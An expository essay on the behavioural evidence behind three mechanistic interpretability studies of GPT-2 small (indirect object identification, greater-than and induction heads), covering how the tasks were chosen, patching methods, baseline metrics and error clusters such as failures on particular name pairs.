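# Behavioural groundwork for three circuit analyses: indirect object identification, greater-than and induction

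## The three tasks and the terms needed to follow them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Behavioural research on these models looks only at which inputs lead to which outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output, and the weights that produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes the two approaches in roughly this way.

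In practice, the second kind of work depends on the first. To find the mechanism behind a behaviour, researchers must first identify the behaviour, find prompts that reliably elicit it, and usually guess how it might arise. Such a guess is a *candidate algorithm*, a step-by-step procedure in human terms that would produce the observed outputs. *Behavioural evidence* is what researchers can learn from inputs and outputs alone, without reading or changing activations. Three behaviours whose mechanisms researchers analysed between 2021 and 2023 are good cases for asking how much that evidence can show.

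### Three behaviours

The natural next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, predicts this word. They named the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object (IO) of "gave". John is the subject, and his name occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction from the position of the last word, "to", which is called END.

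Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the same model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation, so there are 67 right answers, from 33 to 99, whereas the Mary and John sentence has one.

Induction is more abstract. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model raises the probability of B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. After "N" alone, GPT-2 favours common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained how very small models do this, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage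 and colleagues, 2022) studied the behaviour in 34 models of various sizes. The pattern holds for any A and B, so researchers can test it on strings of random tokens that did not appear in any model's training data.

### From text to prediction

Those A's and B's are *tokens*, the pieces into which a model's tokenizer cuts text. GPT-2's default configuration has 50,257 of them, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A common word is one token, while rarer strings are split into several. The tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so the war prompt can stop after "17" and leave the model one token to supply.

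For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the *logit difference*, which is one token's logit minus the other's. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by 1, Mary is about 2.7 times as likely as John, and if it exceeds John's by 3, Mary is about 20 times as likely.

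All of these models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small) that initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to the numbers in it. Elhage and colleagues named the list the *residual stream* and described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at END into logits. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can estimate how much each component added to the score for "Mary". The estimate is slightly rough because the model also rescales the stream before using it.

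Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information from earlier positions to the current one, and each has two separable jobs, determining where to copy from and what to copy. For the first, the head computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The second job uses a different pair of matrices. A head at END that copies names raises the score of whichever name it attends to, "Mary" or "John", so the answer can be wrong even if the copying is flawless.

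This division of labour can be visible in the outputs. Elhage and colleagues found that if a single head in a one-layer model promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In models with more layers, an early head's output can alter a later head's query, its keys or the content it copies.

The other kind of component is the *MLP*, the feed-forward part of each layer. An MLP transforms the stream at one position and cannot move information from another. In the war prompt, the current token at END is "17", so if an MLP there compares candidate years with 32, some attention head must have moved the 32 there.

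GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Layer and head numbers start at zero, and "9.6" means layer 9, head 6.

### Circuits, knockouts and one patch in slow motion

A *circuit* is a subset of these components and the connections among them that, researchers claim, carries out a given behaviour. Hanna and colleagues require a minimal subset that suffices for the task, while Wang and colleagues treat minimality as a separate test. Either way, researchers can test the claim by disabling everything outside the circuit, which should preserve the behaviour, and by disabling the circuit itself, which should remove it.

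Disabling a component is called a *knockout*. The crude method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a typical non-zero input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they switched to *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what stays constant, so the choice of prompts matters. If they had averaged over ordinary Mary and John sentences, the average would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every such sentence. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three different names. These are *contrast inputs*, which match the originals except for the information the task needs.

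A knockout shows that a component matters, but not which of its connections matter. Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to identify those connections. For example, it can test whether head 9.6 affects the answer to the Mary and John sentence directly, rather than through other heads. The contrast input for this test could be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to".

1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence. Store what every head writes, and note Mary's lead over John.
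2. Run it on the Alice, Tom and Kate sentence and store the same things.
3. Go back to Mary and John. At END, give head 9.6 the output it had in the contrast run. Hold every other head at its value from step 1, and let the MLPs compute as usual.
4. Save the residual stream that results at END after the last layer. This is the receiver, the place where the effect is to show up.
5. Run the Mary and John sentence a final time with the saved stream in place of the normal one, and read off the logits.

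If Mary's lead has shrunk, head 9.6 was sending the output information that depends on the names. If the lead has hardly changed, that connection contributes little to the task. One pair of sentences is weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200. Step 5 adds little here because only the conversion to logits is left. It matters when the receiver is inside the model, such as the query of a later head, because everything after that point then has to respond to the change.

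The freezing in step 3 is the important part. Without it, the altered output of 9.6 would also change the outputs of the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, and the change in the logits would combine the effect of 9.6 with theirs. That looser experiment is called *activation patching*. Even with the freezing, the MLPs recompute, so an effect that Wang and colleagues call "direct" may have passed through one or more of them. Hanna and colleagues treated MLPs as components in their own right and patched their connections too.

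The contrast input also determines what a patch measures. The Alice, Tom and Kate sentence has no right answer, so patching from it removes information. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) instead pairs two sentences about Matthew and Robert that differ only in who gives the ring. Patching between them can shift the model's prediction towards the other name.

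Patching does not reveal what a component computes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that localisation finds the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour, which they define as input-output pairs on a particular dataset. The same parts may do something else on a different dataset.

### One output, several procedures

There are three questions to keep apart: what the model outputs, what procedure would give that output, and which components carry out the procedure. They correspond loosely to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarises these as the computational level (the problem a system solves and the ideal solution), the algorithmic level (the processes and representations that approximate that solution) and the implementation level (their physical realisation). But a record of outputs covers less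 than the computational level, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the distinction between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

Still, the Mary and John task shows a gap between the first question and the second. Wang and colleagues describe the rule in two ways. In their introduction, it is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Later, it is to list the names so far, strike out any that occurs twice, and output what remains. The two rules agree on every sentence in their main dataset, so no score on that dataset could favour one over the other. They give different answers only on other kinds of sentence, such as one that also repeats Mary's name.

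The other two tasks have the same problem. A model could answer the war prompt by comparing numbers, or by storing a list of plausible end years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues used start years from 02 to 98, so a table of 97 rows would be enough. For induction, Elhage and colleagues found similar behaviour in one-layer models, which lack the kind of induction heads that two-layer models develop. "Ralph" is often a single token when it has a space in front, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it doesn't. Some heads link "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and make "alph" a more likely next token. The resulting text looks the same as in the Nathan example, but it comes from a stored association between particular tokens, which would be useless on a random string.

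These alternatives aren't just logical possibilities. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a stripped-down version of the Mary and John task with six names and no other words. With one head, the model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. With two heads in a single layer it was always right. The first head wrote, approximately, the sum of the correct and wrong names' vectors, and the second wrote the correct one minus the wrong one. Add them up and the wrong name cancels:

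$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

GPT-2 small reaches the same kind of answer through several layers of heads that depend on one another. The comparison is limited because Adhikari's model saw all 60 possible sequences in training, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it would handle new inputs. But the comparison does show that the task alone doesn't determine how a model solves it.

Even a single model may use several algorithms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of a task within the same model. For indirect object identification, all three models tested had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit could account for the model's behaviour on the other.

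### "Confirmed" and "unforeseen"

Internal tests can rule out some candidate explanations. A prediction is *confirmed* when it matches the result of an internal test that could have contradicted it.

The condition about failure rules out predictions that the architecture guarantees. Suppose someone predicts that attention heads supply the information that separates Mary from John at END, and tests this by replacing the output of every head at END with its output from the contrast run. Mary's lead must vanish, because only heads move information between positions, so we would learn nothing about GPT-2 small from the result.

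A bolder prediction is that the model detects the repetition at the second "John" and passes the result on to END. This can be tested by replacing what the heads write at that position, and the prediction could easily have failed. It would have failed in Adhikari's one-layer model, because with a single layer nothing that a head writes at the second name can reach the final position.

A confirmed prediction, though, supports every algorithm that makes it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They enumerated the possible explanations and found many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms that both passed the strictest intervention tests. The search was feasible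 only because the network was so small. Nobody can run it on GPT-2 small, so nobody knows how many rival explanations remain there.

A mechanism is *unforeseen* when the published behavioural evidence gave no reason to expect it, whether or not it surprised the researchers. A type of head known from earlier work on other models can still count as unforeseen on a new task if nothing in that task's outputs suggested it. Only published evidence counts because researchers may try prompts they never report, and no one else can check hunches based on those.

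## How the three behaviours were found and chosen

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation. Hanna and colleagues studied greater-than in REMIX, a short research programme that Redwood ran. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found the third behaviour, induction, in a different way.

### Redwood's call for behaviours

In 2022, while the indirect-object paper was still forthcoming, Redwood asked the public for more behaviours of GPT-2 small to study. The request, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2 small* (2022), listed three properties of an ideal task:

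1. The task occurs in the model's training text. Ideally a regular expression (a search pattern for text) picks out every instance.
2. A simple heuristic solves it, preferably one that a programmer could write as a Python function. The heuristic may have exceptions.
3. GPT-2 small implements that heuristic.

Redwood required less than the word "implements" suggests. The model's outputs only had to correlate with the heuristic's answers, and the expected answer didn't have to be the model's top choice. A task could therefore qualify on behavioural evidence alone, regardless of how the model computed its answers.

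For indirect objects, Redwood gave the heuristic as "fill in the name that appeared only once so far", one of several wordings that give the same answer on ordinary examples. For acronyms, the heuristic was to join the first letters of the capitalised words, so "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" continues with "BGA". The list also included induction. The example was a hard name like Tchaikovsky, which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into four pieces and a model can finish more easily the second time. Other entries were email addresses built from a person's name and employer, citation numbers that go up by one, and verbs that agree with a distant subject ("The keys to the cabinet" takes "are", despite the singular "cabinet"). Redwood was less interested in closing brackets and close variations of known examples.

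Redwood thought induction and acronyms fitted its criteria best. Indirect object identification met the first criterion less well, because it's hard to write a search pattern that finds exactly the right sentences. Any such search would have had to use an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, since OpenAI never released the original. The criteria are therefore a poor guide to why Redwood chose indirect object identification for its own study. It published them when that study was already under way, and they describe what it wanted next.

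### Under the streetlight

Wang and colleagues say in their paper that they chose indirect object identification because it is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable algorithm. Members of the team have also said they picked it in large part because it is crisp and algorithmic, and therefore easier to interpret. They expected a task with discrete steps to produce discrete components in the model. They also thought a single circuit was more likely to account for most of the model's performance on such a task, whereas a vaguer task might involve many. The sentences are also easy to generate. A template with slots for names, places and objects yields as many as needed, the right answer is always known, and changing the names produces a contrast input.

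They call this practice "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Researchers study behaviours they can already see clearly, and among those they favour the ones they expect to be able to explain.

If researchers keep only the tasks that have a neat heuristic, they are more likely to find neat circuits, and their successes are weak evidence about the behaviours they passed over. The team did select this task for discrete components and a single circuit. They acknowledge that it is probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general, and they suspect that most behaviours of language models consist of masses of correlations and heuristics spread over many components.

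The way the team picked the task hardly affects the claims about this particular circuit, because the interventions that test those claims could have failed for any choice of task. It does weaken the generalisation from one explained behaviour to language models as a whole, which mattered to the team. They studied a real language model instead of a toy one partly because they hoped to show that mechanistic interpretability of large models wasn't doomed.

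A simple heuristic also doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. The standard deviation of the logit difference across sentences is about 40% of the mean, and the team has no good explanation for this variation. They think it likely that different templates use subtly different circuits, and that they found the one most active across the whole set. If so, they only partly succeeded in finding a single circuit, even though they chose the task in the hope of finding one.

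Wang and colleagues defend studying narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms in biology, which have led to discoveries that hold well beyond one species. Their argument that an unrepresentative case can still be worth studying depends on the same mechanisms turning up elsewhere. Some do, such as induction heads, which were first described in two-layer models and reappear in the GPT-2 small circuit, although they do a somewhat different job there. But when Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, some of the heads that directly influenced the answer didn't attend to the two names. Fruit flies are useful because they share so much of their biology with other animals by descent, whereas researchers have to check case by case whether language models share a mechanism.

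*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* proposes that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine-learning methods at changing a behaviour that is easy to elicit and detect, because those methods can train directly on examples of it. All three behaviours here are easy to elicit and detect. That isn't a flaw in studies that aimed to understand a mechanism, but the features that make these tasks convenient to analyse also make them poor choices for showing that interpretability has a practical advantage.

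### Greater-than: a task built for a small model

Hanna and colleagues chose to study mathematics first, then designed a behaviour to suit it. Earlier studies of mathematics in pretrained models had mostly shown what the models could do. Most researchers who had looked inside a model had used one trained specifically on the mathematical task. Hanna and colleagues wanted to see how a model did mathematics it had learned from ordinary text.

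GPT-2 small suited the greater-than researchers because it is small enough to patch component by component, which takes a lot of computation. But it is bad at mathematics, which even much larger models still struggled with at the time, so they set out to "craft a simple task to elicit a mathematical behavior". They chose a comparison between two numbers and put it in a sentence where it might occur naturally, about how long a war or a pilgrimage lasted. Their paper first checks that the model's outputs respect the comparison, then turns to the circuit. They also valued the task's many possible answers, which give the outputs more structure than a choice between two names.

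Greater-than is a simple task, but the greater-than paper doesn't claim that it is the simplest mathematics GPT-2 small can do. Whether the model showed the behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", with two digits in place of YY, the model repeats YY instead of choosing a larger number. A researcher who started with that prompt might have concluded that there was no behaviour to explain.

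One reply to Redwood's call had described a similar behaviour. Its contributor noticed that after "from", a number and "to", GPT-2 small usually continues with another number of the same kind. It followed "from 1874 to" with 1882, "from 89 to" with 93, and "from 5:40 am to" with 8:00 am. The contributor added that for dates and times the model strongly favoured a later value, as one would expect from the way people write. Haoxing Du, who wrote the call, replied that GPT-2 small "clearly knows the rough ordering of numbers in various formats", but seemed quite bad at addition.

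The war prompt has the same "from … to" frame, and its authors thank REMIX for many of the project's ideas, so they may have known of the exchange. But no source confirms this, and the frame is common enough that they could have thought of it independently.

### Induction: heads first, definition later

Anthropic's researchers didn't begin with a prompt. Elhage and colleagues took the simplest transformers they could, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and tried to work out from the weights what these models compute. In a one-layer model they found that most heads, 10 out of 12 by their measure, were largely devoted to copying earlier tokens. To find out which second-layer heads in a two-layer model used the output of which first-layer heads, they set out to score every pair. For a second-layer head's keys, the score was

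$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $h_1$ is a first-layer head and $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is the matrix that determines what it writes. $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ is the matrix that the second-layer head $h_2$ uses to match queries to keys. The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score is high when $h_2$ is sensitive to the kind of information that $h_1$ writes. They subtracted from each score the value they would expect from random matrices.

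This calculation uses only the model's weights, with no input text. Most heads showed no substantial link. A few second-layer heads stood out, all linked to one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues say this is why they first looked at those heads.

The researchers then turned to text and displayed the heads' attention on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where names such as "Dursley" span several tokens. The heads often attended to an earlier occurrence of the token that was about to come, which suggested the induction rule. The researchers acknowledged that one paragraph is weak evidence for a general rule, so they tried the heads on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The heads still attended to the right tokens.

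After publication, a bug was found in the code that computed the scores. The code had computed a different quantity, which happened to respond very strongly to the link between an induction head and a previous-token head and to filter out other links. The corrected scores show that this link is as important as before, and that two of the induction heads also draw on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The faulty scores had made the model look simpler than it was, but they highlighted almost exactly the heads worth examining.

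Researchers already knew that language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and that they can pick up a task from examples in a prompt. But those observations are much broader than the rule about A and B, and many mechanisms could produce them.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads precisely. They admitted that the earlier paper had been "a bit vague" in using the name for heads that showed a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to search for such heads in large models with MLPs, where analysing the weights is much harder, so they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

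This definition is behavioural, but it describes the behaviour of a head, so checking it means reading the head's attention and output, not just the model's inputs and outputs. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position, so heads that work in different ways can all qualify. Later in 2022, Redwood listed induction first among the example tasks in its call and described it purely as a pattern in text.

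### Order on the page and order in the lab

Research rarely follows the order of a published paper, which usually gives the task first, then the algorithm and then the evidence. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both induction papers, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the early evidence in a project is often murky and confusing, and that researchers run the polished experiments once they are fairly sure of the answer. Nanda added that major bugs had invalidated results several times and the team had to rerun the experiments.

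The indirect-object paper is the easiest of the three to misread because of the order in which it presents its findings. Wang and colleagues set out a three-step algorithm before they describe any heads, then present three main classes of heads, one for each step. A reader could take this for a prediction followed by its confirmation. It may have been, but Wang and colleagues don't say when they wrote down the three steps. They chose the task because it has an interpretable algorithm, so they must have had some rule in mind early on, but whether it already had these steps is unknown. The heuristic in Redwood's call can't show whether it did, because the paper was already forthcoming by then.

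Results from inside the model also led the team to change its inputs. For its earlier knockouts, the team averaged over ordinary Mary and John sentences. Knocking out the heads that detect the repeated name then had little effect, because the average preserved the repetition. The team later switched to three-name sentences, so this contrast input was partly a fix for a misleading internal result and not only groundwork laid before the analysis.

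In both studies of GPT-2 small, some behavioural work must have come before any path patching, because the method measures the change in a chosen score on a chosen set of prompts. The score was the logit difference for names and the probability difference for years. The published prompts may not have been the first ones tried, however. Hanna and colleagues credit Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu with initial experiments that formed the basis of the project, but don't describe them.

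That argument can't establish an order for the induction papers, because a score computed from weights needs no prompts. The accounts of the discovery also differ slightly. Nanda, who joined Anthropic after the discovery, said on AXRP that he didn't know the history but guessed that the heads were easy to spot by eye. If tokens 0 to 30 of a text recur as tokens 100 to 130, an induction head attends exactly 99 places back from each repeated token, which produces a clear diagonal stripe on a map of its attention. His guess would put the attention maps before the scores. Both accounts could be true, because the scores that Elhage and colleagues describe concern one particular model. They credit their co-author Chris Olah with discovering induction heads but don't say in which model, and they note that earlier experiments, some on large models, informed the work.

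In both versions, the researchers found the heads while looking inside a model. They may well have been watching how it responded to text at the same time. Elhage and Catherine Olsson had built an internal website where colleagues could edit a passage and see the activations change, and the paper calls it "very important to the evolution of our thinking". Nobody has published the text that people entered there.

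## Baseline measurements of what the models do

For each of the three behaviours, researchers published a measurement of what the models do without intervention. Researchers later used the same scores to measure the effects of interventions, so a search guided by a score will probably miss whatever the score doesn't measure.

### Two names and fifteen templates

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. One is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where B is the subject and A the indirect object. In 13 of the templates, B gives A something, or wants or decides to. In the other two, A and B have had a long argument and B "said to" A. The sentence about Mary and John doesn't exactly match any of the templates. The closest begins with "After" instead of "When".

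The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word on these lists is a single token, so sentences from one template line up position by position, which is necessary for averaging activations across them. Because each name is one token, a single prediction also gives the model's full answer. However, the results cover only names common enough to have their own token.

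Each template comes in two name orders. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the names run John, Mary, John, and the correct answer, Mary, completes the pattern BABA. In the ABBA version, the first sentence names Mary before John. If the dataset had contained only BABA sentences, a model could have scored perfectly by always answering with the second name. On an even mix of the two orders, that strategy gives the correct answer half the time.

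Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 of these sentences. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was 49%.

Expressed as odds, the average logit difference is

$$\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}} = e^{3.56} \approx 35$$

In a typical sentence, the model gives Mary about 35 times the probability of John. The standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40% of its mean, so the odds are about 8 to 1 for a sentence one standard deviation below average and nearly 150 to 1 for a sentence one above. If the logit differences followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of them would fall below zero, which is close to the 0.7% of sentences in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability.

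The logit difference compares only Mary and John, so it doesn't measure the probability given to other tokens. If Mary has 49% and the odds are 35 to 1, John has between 1% and 2%, and about half of the probability goes to other tokens. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because "John gave a drink to" can continue with "the" or "his".

An analyst who uses the logit difference is therefore explaining why the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, including whatever leads the model to predict a name in the first place. The head in Adhikari's tiny model that wrote the sum of the two names' vectors would contribute almost nothing to the logit difference, provided the two vectors are about equally long. Wang and colleagues also reported the probability, but they judged their interventions by the logit difference. The choice is reasonable,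 since otherwise the search would turn up much of what GPT-2 small needs to write any English sentence. But their circuit explains only the choice between two names, which is part of how the model comes to write "Mary".

### Years that split in two

Hanna and colleagues had to work around GPT-2's tokenizer. It splits "1732" into "17" and "32", but it gives frequent strings a single token, including multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. Because "1700" is one token, "17" followed by "00" never occurs in ordinary text given to GPT-2. A very low probability for "00" in the war prompt could therefore mean either that the model had compared 00 with 32 or that it had never been trained on that pair of tokens.

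Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every single-token year. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, which left a range from 02 to 98, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer that the tokenizer would actually produce. They combined the years with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as wars and pilgrimages, which they found using FrameNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the year pool in two ways that don't quite agree. In one description, the century runs from 11 through 17, which allows at most 7 × 97 = 679 start years. In the other, there are 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899.

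Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts, averaged its predictions for each start year and plotted them as a heatmap, with start years on one axis and possible end years on the other. Years up to and including the start year get little probability and the years just after it get much more, which produces a sharp edge in the heatmap. The probability falls again some 15 to 20 years after the start year, and Hanna and colleagues suggest that this reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last in the training data. "Greater-than" describes the edge but not this later fall, because a pure comparison would treat all years after the start year alike.

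To put numbers on this they defined two measures. Let $YY$ be the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of end year $y$. The *probability difference* is

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

and the *cutoff sharpness* is

$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Both run from −1 to 1. Here is an invented set of predictions for a war that began in 1732:

| Next token | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 40 | 50 | not a two-digit year |
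|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probabilities of the years after 32 add up to 0.84 and those of the other years to 0.06, so the probability difference is 0.78. The cutoff sharpness is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31, or 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07.

GPT-2 small's real scores were similar, with a probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). Since probabilities can't add up to more than one, that probability difference means that invalid years received at most about 9% on average. A model that ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly from 00 to 99 would have an average probability difference of about −2%, so GPT-2 small is clearly using the start year or favouring late years in general.

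The probability difference can't distinguish between those two possibilities. A model that answered "99" to every prompt would score 100%, better than GPT-2 small, without looking at the start year. This is why Hanna and colleagues added the cutoff sharpness, which for that model is zero at every start year except 98. But a model that always answered with the next year would score 100% on both measures while only counting up by one. GPT-2 small doesn't do this, since the heatmap shows its probability spread over many later years. Its cutoff sharpness also varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

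Hanna and colleagues also checked the model's top answers. The top answer was a valid year in every prompt, and 98.6% of the top five answers were valid. In another check, they removed the final "17" from the prompts, so that the model had to supply the century. A valid continuation was then either a century no earlier than the start year's or a four-digit year no earlier than the start year. The model's 100 most likely tokens had 95% of the probability, and valid continuations made up 94% of that share, or 89% of the total.

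The graded score suits circuit work better than a perfect top-1 score, which would have changed little when a patch did moderate damage. It is sensitive to anything that moves probability from one side of the start year to the other. Unlike the logit difference, it falls if probability moves to words that aren't years. It doesn't depend on which later year the model prefers, so a component that only made the predicted wars shorter or longer could leave it unchanged.

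### Loss at token 50 and token 500

Olsson and colleagues needed a measure that would work on ordinary text for models of many sizes, so they used the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" for the fact that models predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Their *in-context learning score* compares two positions in a passage and averages over many passages:

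$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

Olsson and colleagues give the subtraction in both orders. In the order used here, a higher score means that the extra context helped more. By token 50 a reader can tell a text's language and the kind of document it is, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token passages. Olsson and colleagues describe both positions as somewhat arbitrary and found that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

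They then followed the score through training. Before a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, the score was below 0.15 nats. By about 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 means the right token is typically about 1.5 times as likely at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. For large models the rise took perhaps 1% to 2% of training. The final score was also much the same across model sizes, although most abilities improve gradually and with scale. The exception was one-layer models, which never developed much in-context learning.

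Given this pattern, something that needs at least two layers appears to form in a narrow window of training. Induction heads form in the same window, so they are an obvious candidate. But the score doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. A model could get the same score by repeating names, keeping to the topic or picking up an author's style. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but accepted it because the score measures how much a model learns from context overall, without depending on which tasks a researcher thinks to test.

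Models may keep changing how they use context after 5 billion tokens even though the score stays flat, because the score is a difference between two losses that both keep falling. Suppose a model's losses at tokens 50 and 500 are 4.0 and 3.6 at one stage and 3.0 and 2.6 later. The score is 0.4 both times, but the later model is better at both positions. Olsson and colleagues point out that reducing a loss by a fixed amount is probably harder when the loss is already lower, so additional mechanisms may be at work by the end of training.

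They also compared a model's loss on each token before and after the rise, using the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, as Elhage and colleagues had done earlier. Most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, became much easier to predict. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions and the model now predicted it again. This new error is more specific evidence than the improvement at repeated phrases, which could have had many causes, because it is exactly the kind of error that the induction rule would produce. It comes from only one passage, though, and would have been hidden among the improvements in an average loss.

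### The sentences behind the 99.3%

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (IOI stands for indirect object identification) tests GPT-2 small on every sentence that the BABA templates, names, places and objects can produce, about 9 million, instead of a random sample. The model gave the subject's name a higher logit than the indirect object's name in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 sentences.

That is nearly twice the 0.7% in the random sample, but the two figures are compatible. The enumeration leaves out the ABBA order, which could account for the whole difference if those sentences rarely fail. It also weights the templates differently. A template with slots for a place and an object generates many more sentences than one with slots for names only, so the two templates about an argument make up little of the enumeration.

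The errors are not scattered evenly. When Lisa is the subject, the mean logit difference is about 1.8, roughly half of what Wang and colleagues found across all names. With certain other names it almost disappears:

| Indirect object, with Lisa as subject | Mean logit difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Alicia | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Michelle | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Samantha | 0.23 | 1.11 |
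| Lindsay | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The model performs at about chance when the names are Lisa and Katie. A random sample would hardly show this, because a list of 100 names gives 9,900 ordered pairs, and only about ten of the 100,000 sampled sentences would have Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object.

The post overstates the problem when it says GPT-2 doesn't do the task for Lisa. A mean of 1.8 corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 for the right name. Lisa is the subject of only about 93,000 of the 9 million sentences, so even if GPT-2 had failed on all of them, about a quarter of the 125,000 errors would involve other subjects. The mean and spread, again assuming a bell curve, suggest that it fails on roughly 9% of the Lisa sentences, which is some 8,000 errors. Lisa is the clearest cluster, but most of the failures must involve other subjects.

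Larger models made far fewer errors. GPT-2 medium preferred the wrong name in 0.044% of the sentences and GPT-2 large in 0.064%. A quick search for similar clusters in their errors found nothing of interest.

A cluster like this, which the average of 3.56 doesn't show, is useful for explaining a circuit. If the model follows a rule that applies to any pair of names, it shouldn't matter which names appear, so the Lisa and Katie cases suggest that the rule is incomplete or that something else competes with it.

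### An audit that found 79.7%

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported a much lower figure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts and counted 239 as correct, or 79.7%. At the error rate that Wang and colleagues measured, 300 prompts should yield about two failures, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi found 61. They describe their figure as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, which can't be right if Wang and colleagues' figure is 99.3%.

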